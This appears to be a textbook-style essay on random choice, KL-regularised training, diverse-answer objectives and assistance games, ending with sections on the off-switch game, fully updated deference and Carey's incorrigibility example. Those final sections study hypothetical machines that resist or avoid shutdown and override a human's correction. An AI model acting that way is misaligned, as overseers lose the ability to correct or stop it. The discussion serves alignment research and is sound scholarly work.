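*Choice overload* occurs when more options make people less likely to choose any of them. If choosing nothing counts as an option, adding alternatives makes people more likely to choose nothing, which violates regularity.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting booth in a California supermarket that displayed either 6 or 24 jams. Of the shoppers who stopped, 30% bought a jam when the booth displayed 6, but only 3% did when it displayed 24. The larger display attracted 60% of passers-by and the smaller one 40%, so the shoppers who stopped may have differed between the two conditions. That difference can't explain the whole result, because the share of all passers-by who bought a jam also fell, from about 12% with the smaller display to 2% with the larger one.

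The experiment is not a strict test of regularity, however, because Iyengar and Lepper changed the display that shoppers saw first, not the menu they chose from. In both conditions, shoppers bought the jam from the ordinary shelves, where the full range was available.

Choice overload has also been hard to reproduce. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between experiments. In 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare or people had no clear preferences beforehand. Large menus therefore seem to discourage choice only under certain conditions.

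Difficulty may matter even on small menus. Dohmen and Gerasimou ran an experiment with menus of at most four lotteries and let participants avoid choosing at a small expected cost. Participants seldom did so, and mainly when no lottery was clearly better or the lotteries were complicated.

Walking away from a large menu isn't necessarily irrational. Comparing 24 jams takes time, and a shopper may think a good jam is worth a minute of her time but not ten. A single value function could cover both the jam and the effort. Her choices violate regularity only if we describe the outcome as "no jam" in both cases and leave out the effort she avoided.

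### When the menu carries information

A person can also learn something about the options on a menu from what else is on it. In a 1957 example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon when the waiter offers salmon or steak. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also has snails and frogs' legs. The diner dislikes both, but he switches to steak because he takes their being on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen.

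Suppose salmon is worth 6 to a diner in any restaurant, while steak is worth 10 from a good kitchen and 0 from a bad one. If he thinks the kitchen is equally likely to be good or bad, steak has an expected value of 5 and he chooses salmon. If a longer menu raises his probability of a good kitchen to 0.8, steak has an expected value of 8 and he switches. Adding options has increased the probability that he chooses steak from 0 to 1, so no distribution over rankings of the dishes fits his choices. Yet his value function has stayed the same. The value of steak to him depends on how well it is cooked, so it would be a mistake to assign it a fixed value.

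Hasan and colleagues note that some researchers explain decoy effects in a similar way. To see how this could work, suppose a shopper knows only that the values of two brands are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so each has an expected value of 1/2. She then learns that the first brand is better than a third, whose value is drawn independently from the same range. The first brand's expected value rises to 2/3, because it is the better of two random brands. She has learned nothing about the second brand, so she has good reason to choose the first.

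This explanation is plausible when people are unsure how good the options are. It is less convincing for the gambles, because the description already gives the prize and the probability, and the decoy adds no information about either. People might still use the comparison as a hint if they find it hard to work out how much they value a gamble. But the hint should then also help when a wheel shows the probabilities, since people estimated them accurately from the pictures and rarely chose the decoy. Yet the decoy had almost no effect in those experiments.

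## When does it make sense for the policy to randomise?

For a single decision, a policy that maximises expected value never needs to randomise. Suppose it chooses each option x with probability π(x), and V(x) is the option's credence-weighted average value. The policy's expected value is

Σ π(x) V(x).

A policy's expected value is a weighted average of the options' values, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Always taking the option with the highest V therefore does at least as well as any mix. In the three-option example, V is 6 for A, 7 for B and 4 for C, so a policy that sometimes picks A or C has an expected value below 7. Randomising lowers the expected value unless the policy only mixes options that tie for the highest V.

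The argument extends to series of decisions. A policy can toss a coin at the start to choose which of several complete plans to follow. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), which studies a machine serving several people, points out that such a policy's expected value to each person is the average of the plans' values, weighted by their probabilities. So for any weights we put on the people, some plan is at least as good as the coin toss.

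*Why Be Random?* (2021) accepts that this argument leaves little reason to randomise except to break ties, but makes an exception for agents with limited memory. Suppose a machine must water a plant on exactly one of two days, but can't tell the days apart or remember on the second what it did on the first. Always watering kills the plant, and so does never watering. Tossing a coin each day saves it half the time. The linearity argument doesn't apply because the machine can't follow the plan "water on the first day only".

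The argument also assumes that an option's value doesn't depend on how likely the policy is to choose it. That assumption fails against an opponent who can predict the choice, which is why footballers vary the direction of their penalty kicks. In the remaining cases where randomising makes sense, the goal is something other than maximising the expected value of a single choice.

### Guarding against the worst value function

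A cautious policy might judge each mix of options by its expected value under whichever candidate value function rates it lowest. Suppose only A and C are available, and the policy picks A with probability q. The mix is worth 10q under function 1 and 10(1 − q) under function 2. Either option alone guarantees only 0, but an even mix guarantees an expected value of 5. This calculation doesn't use the credences, so the answer would be the same if function 1 had a credence of 0.99.

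If B is also available, choosing it guarantees 7 without randomising. No mix of A, B and C can guarantee more, because the average value across the two functions is 5 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C.

Without B, randomising helps because A and C are indivisible. If the policy could take half of each, and the result were worth 5 under both functions, it would have the same guarantee without randomising. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion–Making Under Uncertainty*, studied decisions in which the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. They proved that for any measure of risk that is averse to this kind of ignorance, there is some problem in which a random decision strictly beats every deterministic one. The problems in their proof have options that the decision-maker can't blend, such as whole-number choices.

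The guarantee of 5 holds only before the coin lands. After the toss, the policy will take either A or C, and each is worth 0 under one of the value functions. Applying the same rule again would favour another toss over acting on the result, and this could repeat forever. A worst-case policy that randomises must therefore commit to the outcome of the toss. If the worst case is judged after the toss, there is no reason to randomise.

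### Why people randomise on purpose

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) models random choice as a deliberate plan, whereas the models discussed so far attribute it to changing values or error. The decision-maker ranks lotteries over final outcomes and chooses the mix she ranks highest from all possible mixes of the options on the menu. She values randomising only for the lottery it produces, and she can strictly prefer a mix to every individual option only if her preferences violate expected-value maximisation.

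In a special case of the model, the decision maker has several utility functions for money. For each lottery and each function, she works out the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that is exactly as good as the lottery according to that function. She then scores the lottery by its smallest certainty equivalent. If a lottery's certainty equivalents are $40 under one function and $30 under another, it scores $30. This worst-case rule doesn't need an outside source for a common scale, because all the certainty equivalents are in dollars.

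The same rule helps to explain Allais's problem. A sure $30 is worth $30 under every function, so caution lowers the scores of risky lotteries but not those of sure amounts. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, with finitely many utility functions, a decision-maker who follows this rule strictly prefers to randomise in some choices if and only if she gives certainty extra weight in some choices.

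Deliberate mixing violates regularity, because adding an option can raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Suppose option D is worth 4.9 under both functions. From A and D, the worst-case policy always chooses D, because any chance of A lowers the expected value under function 2. If C is added, an even mix of A and C guarantees an expected value of 5 under either function, which beats D, so the probability of A rises from 0 to 1/2. A is useful only in combination with C, whereas a value function drawn at random assigns a value to each option separately.

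Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, if the underlying preferences are continuous, any deliberate mixing beyond tie-breaking leads to a violation of regularity on some menu. But a decision-maker can want to randomise without violating regularity. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (2015) studies one who maximises expected value minus a penalty that rises ever more steeply with the probability of each option. She also spreads her choices but satisfies regularity, because the penalty favours spreading in general rather than particular combinations of options.

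Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people randomise on purpose. They gave 80 students repeated choices between two lotteries and paid them for one round picked at random, so choosing one lottery once and the other twice over three repeats was equivalent to randomising between them with probabilities of one-third and two-thirds. In one question, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens (worth five cents each) with equal probability, and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. At first, the questions were repeated several times, far apart and without warning. Later, the students faced the same question three times in a row and knew in advance that they would.

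| Behaviour | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Varied their answers when repeats were far apart | 90% |
| Varied their answers when repeats came in a row | 71% |
| Paid a token for a coin toss to decide at least once | 29% |

Students' answers varied almost only on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. When a difficult question came up three times in a row, the median student took 7 seconds to answer it the first time and 2 seconds each time after that, which suggests that students were carrying out a plan. Among students who varied their answers when the same question was repeated consecutively, and whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 79% said they had done it deliberately. Many mentioned hedging or diversification.

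Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that repeating a question several times in a row doesn't rule out that students draw a new value function at random each time. Such draws are less able to explain why some students paid for a coin toss, because whichever function a student drew, at least one of the lotteries would be as good as the toss, and choosing it would save her the token. The evidence for deliberate randomising is therefore stronger for the 29% who paid than for the larger group who only varied their answers.

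The pattern held in other settings. With stakes ten times higher, 13 of 26 students varied their answers to a question asked three times in a row, and 24 of 57 did so when choosing how to divide money among three people. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli repeated the main experiment while tracking mouse movements. They found that 84% of participants varied their answers when the repeats were far apart, and 65% did when the repeats were in a row.

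Conflicting values may make people more willing to leave a decision to chance. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants could take €7.50 for themselves, take €5 and have another person get €5 too, or let a coin decide. About a third chose the coin, compared with only 6% when the options were money or a mug for themselves. The survey also reports early evidence that people who like to randomise over gains dislike doing so over losses, which caution alone doesn't predict. These findings are about how people choose, so someone who thinks expected value is the right standard can still regard randomising as a mistake.

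### Randomness that comes from training

AI developers often train a policy in a way that makes it random whether or not there is any doubt about values. They penalise it for moving away from a *reference policy* r, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The policy maximises

Σ π(x) V(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / r(x)).

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is 0 when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets the size of the penalty. Because the penalty isn't linear in the probabilities, the best policy is usually a mix:

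π(x) ∝ r(x) exp(V(x)/β),

where ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. To check this, we can rewrite the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence of π from this policy. That is largest when the two coincide. If the reference policy is uniform, the formula is the logit model with every value divided by β.

Now suppose V is the credence-weighted average of several value functions. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

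π(x) ∝ π₁(x)^p₁ × π₂(x)^p₂ × … × πₙ(x)^pₙ,

where πᵢ is the best policy for function i alone with the same penalty. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, derive this for any weighted sum of rewards. When the weights add up to 1, as credences do, the reference policy cancels out. The result is a *geometric pool* of the separate policies. Drawing one of those policies at random gives a *linear pool* instead, in which the probability of x is p₁π₁(x) + p₂π₂(x) + … + pₙπₙ(x).

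With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the two pools differ sharply in the three-option example.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on function 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Trained on function 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Linear pool (drawing) | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Geometric pool (averaging) | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Neither separate policy chooses B more than 5% of the time, yet the geometric pool chooses it 71% of the time. The policy for function 2 gives A a probability of only about 0.00004, and multiplying by a power of that number lowers A's probability in the pool. The policy for function 1 does the same to C, but neither policy gives B a very low probability. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one policy gives an option a probability of exactly zero and so rules it out of the pool.

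The geometric pool also has a higher expected value under both value functions, about 7.5 under function 1 and 5.3 under function 2, compared with 6.0 and 4.1 for the linear pool. But like averaging, it depends on how the value functions are scaled. If we multiply function 2 by 10, the geometric pool chooses C almost every time, while the linear pool's probability of choosing C rises only from 0.38 to 0.40.

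None of this randomness comes from doubt about values. If we knew the values were 6, 7 and 4, a policy trained on them would choose with exactly the same probabilities as the geometric pool. If we reduce β to 0.1, the policy chooses B more than 99.99% of the time, even though the credences are still 0.6 and 0.4.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) compares linear and geometric pools by whether each member gains from joining. It defines a member's value for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the member gives that outcome. The paper proves that a linear pool, which it compares to picking a dictator at random, can never benefit one member without harming another. A geometric pool can benefit every member if there are at least three outcomes.

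For example, suppose one policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03, and another with probabilities 0.03, 0.90 and 0.07. An equally weighted geometric pool chooses B with probability 0.908. Each member's expected value is −0.386 when it acts alone, −0.403 in the linear pool and −0.381 in the geometric pool. Both members gain from the geometric pool because it chooses their shared favourite slightly more often than they do. This result depends on the members being random to begin with, because a policy that always chose its favourite would have nothing to gain.

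Hamidieh and colleagues used geometric pooling to combine language models, each trained on one reward. For a new reward that combined the old ones, the pool achieved most of the improvement that fresh training would have brought. The match isn't exact, partly because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and pooling the probabilities of each token only approximates pooling the probabilities of whole answers.

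### Offering several answers at once

Randomising has a clearer purpose when the policy can offer several options and somebody else will keep the best one. A chatbot might write several drafts of a letter without knowing which style the user wants. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an objective for such cases called ROSA, short for Randomized Objectives, Set Actions. In its main version, we draw n options Y₁, …, Yₙ independently from the same policy, draw a value function according to credence, and score the set by its best member:

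J(π) = Σ pᵢ E[max(vᵢ(Y₁), …, vᵢ(Yₙ))],

where E means the expected value over the policy's draws. With n = 1, this is ordinary averaging. With more draws it is no longer linear in the policy's probabilities, because a second copy of the same option adds nothing to the set.

In the three-option example with two draws, the best policy picks A with probability 0.39, B with 0.39 and C with 0.22. Its expected score is about 7.97, compared with 7 for always offering B. If the user receives only one draft, the same policy scores 5.9 on average, which is worse than always offering B. The gain depends on the user being able to recognise the better draft.

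The case for randomising also depends on drawing the options independently. A policy that could choose both together would offer A and C every time and score 10. If we treat each pair as a single option, the linearity argument applies again and randomising is unnecessary. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss a related method, where a model writes several answers in sequence so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. They note that this requires long outputs and a model that reliably follows the format, while independent draws can run in parallel.

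Suppose each value function gives 1 to a different answer and 0 to everything else. If the policy gives answer i a probability of πᵢ, at least one of n draws will match it with probability 1 − (1 − πᵢ)ⁿ. When n is at least 2, each equal increase in πᵢ raises this probability by less than the one before, so if the credences are equal, the best policy gives each of these answers the same probability.

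Let pᵢ be the credence in answer i, πᵢ the probability of choosing it on each draw, and n the number of draws. When the credences differ, the best policy makes pᵢ(1 − πᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ equal for all the answers it uses, since otherwise it could gain by shifting probability from one to another. Suppose there are two draws and the credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best policy then gives the answers probabilities of about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03, because 0.5 × 0.387, 0.3 × 0.645 and 0.2 × 0.968 all equal about 0.194. These probabilities differ from the credences, and they change with the number of draws.

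| Number of draws | Answer 1 (credence 0.5) | Answer 2 (credence 0.3) | Answer 3 (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

With few draws, the policy favours the most likely answer, and with many it can cover all three almost equally. GX-Chen and colleagues report an experiment with eight draws in which the trained policy covered six reward functions in proportion to their weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. For six separate answers with these weights and eight draws, their formula gives probabilities of about 0.25 for the first, 0.20 for each of the next two and 0.12 for each of the rest, which are roughly but not exactly proportional to the weights.

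The researchers also trained a small model on two rewards that were exact opposites. The average reward was zero for every output, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training, but with ROSA it learned to produce both kinds of answer. In another test, they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which rewarded correct answers within a different range of lengths. After ordinary training, the model's answers were mostly 400 to 1,600 characters long, whereas after training with ROSA it gave answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems.

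One experiment tested ROSA under uncertainty about which reward is right by giving each mathematics problem a panel of eight simulated judges. Each judge gave a reward of 1 to any response that matched its own target answer. Depending on the run, six, three or one of the eight had the correct target, and the model had no information about which. With wrong judges on the panel, ROSA performed better than training on the average reward. It also did better than two pessimistic methods, one using the lowest of the eight rewards and the other using their mean minus their standard deviation.

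The pessimistic methods were weak baselines in this setting. No response can match two different targets, so whenever the judges disagree, every response has a lowest reward of 0 and the method that maximises the lowest reward cannot rank them. The other method, which subtracts the standard deviation from the mean reward, fails when most judges are wrong. If three of the eight judges are correct, the right answer has a mean reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.48, so it scores −0.11, while an answer that no judge accepts scores 0. The comparison with average-reward training is more informative.

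Models trained with ROSA on the noisy panels also did better on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition that the training hadn't covered. The score was how often at least one of several attempts was correct, which is close to what ROSA trains for. The result therefore supports using ROSA when somebody can check several answers, but not necessarily when the model gets only one attempt.

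## What changes when the policy can learn or ask?

An averaging policy's doubts about values start to affect what it does once it can learn more before it chooses.

### The value of asking

In the three-option example, the best choice without further information is B, worth 7. Suppose the policy can first ask which function is right and get a reliable answer. The policy takes A if the answer is function 1, which has probability 0.6, and C if it is function 2. Either way the policy gets 10, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the value by less than 3.

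In general, averaging now gives the left-hand side of this inequality, and averaging after a reliable answer gives the right-hand side:

maxₓ Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ(x) ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ maxₓ vᵢ(x).

The inequality holds because each function ranks its own best option at least as high as the option chosen by averaging. The two sides are equal if one option is best under every function with positive credence, in which case there is no need to ask.

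An unreliable answer is worth less. The table shows how the value changes with the probability that the answer is correct, whichever function is right.

| Accuracy | Choice after "function 1" | Choice after "function 2" | Expected value | Worth of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | B | B | 7 | 0 |
| 70% | A | B | 7.42 | 0.42 |
| 80% | A | C | 8 | 1 |
| 100% | A | C | 10 | 3 |

If the answer is right 70% of the time, hearing "function 1" raises the credence in that function to 0.78, which makes A better than B. Hearing "function 2" lowers it to 0.39, and B is still best. If the answer is right less than about 61% of the time, neither answer changes the choice, so the question is worthless even though the answer carries some information.

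These figures depend on the common scale. If we multiply function 2 by 10, a reliable answer is worth 6 instead of 3.

A policy that draws one value function and acts as if it were right has no reason to ask which one is right. A reliable answer would raise the policy's expected value from 5.2 to 10, but once it has drawn function 1, it already treats A as worth 10.

An averaging policy can also go wrong by judging its later choices by its present values, a mistake described in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015). By today's averages, A is worth 6 and C is worth 4. Asking leads to A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, so asking appears to be worth only 5.2. That is less than A's 6, so the policy does not ask. To avoid this mistake, the policy must value each later choice by the function it will then believe to be right.

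### Preference for flexibility

Someone who expects to learn more about her values also has a reason to keep her options open. The economist David Kreps studied this in 1979 using choices in which a person picks a menu today and an option from it later. The table compares two policies. One will learn which value function is right before the second choice, and the other is certain that A, B and C are worth 6, 7 and 4.

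| Menu | Value if the policy will learn | Value if it is certain |
|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 7 |
| A, B | 8.8 | 7 |
| B, C | 8.2 | 7 |
| A, C | 10 | 6 |
| A, B, C | 10 | 7 |

The certain policy would never give up any value to add an option to a menu that contains B. The uncertain policy would give up as much as 1.8 to add A. It would also trade B for A and C, even though B is its best choice if it has to decide today. A compromise option like B may lose all its value once the policy can learn.

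Kreps proved that a person who can rank all menus behaves as if she will later learn her value function if and only if her ranking meets two conditions. First, a menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. Second, if adding some options to a menu makes it no better, adding them to any larger menu that contains the original makes no difference.

Choices between menus can therefore reveal uncertainty that an averaging policy's choices between options conceal. They still don't separate credence from scale.

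### Assistance games

So far the answer has simply arrived. In practice it comes from a person, who has to decide what to reveal, and a machine has to interpret what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game between a human and a machine, now usually called an *assistance game*:

1. Chance selects a parameter θ that fixes the human's reward function. The human observes θ. The machine knows only the probability of each possible θ.
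2. In each round, both players see the state of the world and choose an action.
3. Their actions determine the next state, possibly with some randomness, and a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ.
4. Both players receive that same reward, so the machine's goal is to maximise the human's reward function without knowing what it is.

The machine can treat everything the human does as evidence about θ. She has a reason to act informatively, because she benefits when the machine understands her. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found such teaching behaviour when they solved larger games of this kind. In earlier methods, the number of human strategies to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible reward parameters. Malik and colleagues removed that exponential factor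 by using the fact that the human knows θ. Their method also works when the human isn't fully rational.

### The off-switch condition

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action worth U to the person, but it is uncertain about U. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

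If the human knows U and chooses rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the expected value over the machine's credences. The machine's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from waiting can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. In the three-option example, suppose the machine proposes to replace B with A. The swap gains 3 under function 1 and loses 7 under function 2. Acting at once has an expected value of −1, and stopping is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, because the swap then happens only under function 1. Adding A to the menu containing only B was also worth 1.8.

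Waiting helps only if the human's decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and stopping, so the machine would have no reason to protect the switch.

The next table shows how the comparison changes as the machine becomes more confident in function 1. In the last column, the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

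| Credence in function 1 | Act at once | Wait for a reliable human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.34 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.02 |
| 0.99 | 2.9 | 2.97 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |

When the human is reliable, the advantage of waiting shrinks with the machine's uncertainty and disappears at a credence of 1. Waiting for an error-prone human becomes a net loss above a credence of about 0.95, because the expected loss from good proposals she blocks by mistake exceeds the expected gain from bad ones she stops.

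Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar condition for a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/s)), where a larger s means more errors. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′(U) measures how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and a correction is any decision that overrides the machine's best guess. The first term is the machine's gain from corrections being related to U, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second is the loss corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the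 toddler an off switch.

A designer could make the machine defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the machine would then produce less value. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating the uncertainty lost more value when the machine had more actions to choose from.

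### Learning the human's values from her preferences

The off-switch game takes the machine's beliefs about U as given. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) formalized the game further but still gave the machine no way to learn. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also object that this version treats an irrational human as someone who picks whatever is worst for her. They recast the problem as a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message about it.

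In their version, the message is a list of the human's choices between pairs of options. The machine starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth value functions, and updates it on those choices. It then decides whether to replace the current option with a new one, do nothing, or defer to the human. A rational human always picks the option she values more, while a *boundedly rational* one compares the values with a random error added to each, as in Thurstone's model.

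| | Machine certain of the human's values | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational human | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is at least as high as that of acting or doing nothing |

A machine overseen by a fallible human defers to her only if it represents its own uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a human who can't tell apart options of nearly equal value. They also show that forcing her to choose between options she finds incomparable makes her look error-prone.

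If communication carries a penalty, the tie in the table disappears, and a machine that is certain of the human's values never defers, even to a rational human. An uncertain machine defers only when the expected benefit of deferring exceeds the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to keep her supervisory role shouldn't penalise the machine for asking. They also find that she has no reason to misreport her preferences, since the machine is trying to satisfy them, except possibly in a one-off game where she knows beforehand which random error she will make.

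To test how accurately the machine must calculate its uncertainty, Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 value functions and generated 30 noisy choices from each. They compared four methods. One kept only the most probable value function, as a standard neural network would. Two approximated the updated distribution by a Gaussian, and the fourth used slower sampling without that approximation. The machine never deferred when it kept a single estimate. The other three methods led to similar decisions, and sampling came closest to the optimal ones.

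The theorem already implies the result for the single estimate. The similarity of the other three is more informative, since it suggests that a rough estimate of uncertainty may be good enough. But the simulated values came from the type of distribution that the machine assumed, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when that assumption is wrong.

### Estimating uncertainty and choosing questions

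*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour such as a person driving a car, which is much more complex than thirty choices between options that vary along one line. Its Bayesian form produces a distribution over reward functions. Calculating that distribution has taken a lot of computation, because checking each candidate reward function means working out the best behaviour under it.

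*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reverses the calculation by first estimating a distribution over Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It then calculates the immediate reward in one step, by subtracting the discounted value of the best action in the next state from Q(s, a).

On 100 small grid worlds, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. Overconfidence like AVRIL's would lead a machine to act when it should ask. It also made AVRIL worse at choosing which demonstrations to request. AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests, while the new method nearly matched a slow sampling method used as the standard. As in the previous experiment, the simulated experts in the grid worlds made the kind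 of errors that the new method assumed. Bajgar and colleagues also trained their method on screen images from two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders.

A machine that knows what it is unsure about can also choose better questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learns how to carry objects from demonstrations and then asks a person to compare pairs of movements. Its reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance from a hot stove or from a person. At each step, it asks the question with the largest expected information gain,

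H(w) − E[H(w | answer)],

where w is the list of weights and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the robot's credences are.

People who demonstrate a task tend to neglect some features, so the robot can end up confident but wrong about them. Merker and colleagues use an existing method to detect these features and erase what the robot inferred about them, while keeping what it learned about the rest. They also set the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. The robot's questions then focus on the neglected features, and it tells the person which features to consider when answering.

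In simulations, the corrected starting point improved on standard question selection by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with human users, the corrected starting point and the explanations each helped the robot recover the reward, and they worked better together.

However, a question can provide information without being worth asking. In the three-option example, an answer that was 60% accurate carried information but was worth nothing, because it could not change the choice. A robot that maximises information gain may therefore ask about differences that don't affect what it should do. This matters less for a robot that will face many different tasks, because a weight that is irrelevant today may determine a later choice.

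### What happens when the machine has learned enough

The incentive to defer depends on the human knowing something that the machine doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, develops this into an objection to relying on value uncertainty for control.

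The article considers a machine with a credence of one third in each of three value functions. No outcome is nearly best under all three. The machine starts to pursue function 1 and sees its programmers approaching the off switch. It infers that function 1 is wrong and divides its credence equally between the other two. Suppose the best compromise between those two is worth 5 under each, while the programmers, who know which is right, would achieve an outcome worth 7 without the machine. If those are the only alternatives, the machine prefers to be switched off.

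But the machine may instead be able to avoid being switched off, keep watching the programmers until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function itself. If the machine is more capable than they are, this plan might be worth 10. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

Arbital argues that making the machine believe it can't learn any more wouldn't prevent this either. If people's behaviour depends on the right value function, the machine can learn by watching them. If their behaviour doesn't depend on it, the machine has no reason to think that people would do better than it would. Any uncertainty that no evidence can resolve becomes part of a fixed average, and the machine acts as if it were certain of that average.

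One reply is that a machine that has learned everything relevant about a person's values would resist her only when resisting served those values. A contributor to the online discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda* takes this view and wants an AI that does good things whether or not it keeps deferring. The reply works if the machine starts with some credence in the right value function and interprets the evidence correctly. But the same contributor concedes that we have no satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what we observe.

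Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It might welcome advice on the colour, which it is uncertain about, but it has no doubt about making paperclips. Value uncertainty therefore gives people temporary control over an AI that is learning the right values, but much less protection against one that will end up with the wrong values, which is when they most need to be able to switch it off.

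### Errors in the machine's starting assumptions

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove a machine's incentive to obey. In the example, a parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe plan is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead. With that error, the risky plan appears to be worth 2 or 54, so the machine chooses it whatever the human recommends.

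The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, so the loss of 50 reduces the expected value by 2.5. Every other case is worth at most 2, which leaves the expected value negative whatever the human does. Switching the machine off would be worth 0, but the off switch doesn't help because the faulty machine prefers its plan to obeying.

If the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the human can recommend the safe plan and press the switch if the machine ignores her. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the machine will then avoid situations in which the switch works, if it can. Carey tries giving the machine a reward for shutting down equal to the value it would otherwise expect. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the machine's expected value, but fails if it increases that value even slightly.

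Carey adds that a wrong prior (wrong initial credences) would cause the same problem. In the off-switch table, suppose function 2 is right, but the machine starts with a credence of 0.99 in function 1 and knows that the human errs 10% of the time. It acts at once, expecting to gain 2.9, and loses 7. Even if it saw her press the switch first, its credence in function 1 would fall only to about 0.92, and it would still expect to gain about 2.2 by ignoring her. If its credence in function 1 started at 1, no evidence could lower it.

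The machine could test its assumptions before relying on them. Carey discusses a proposal in which the machine follows the human's instructions for a fixed number of steps, checks whether its model predicted them, and defers permanently if the predictions were poor. This catches some errors, but a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one may treat them as the same action, predict perfectly that the human will choose it, and then carry out the bad one.

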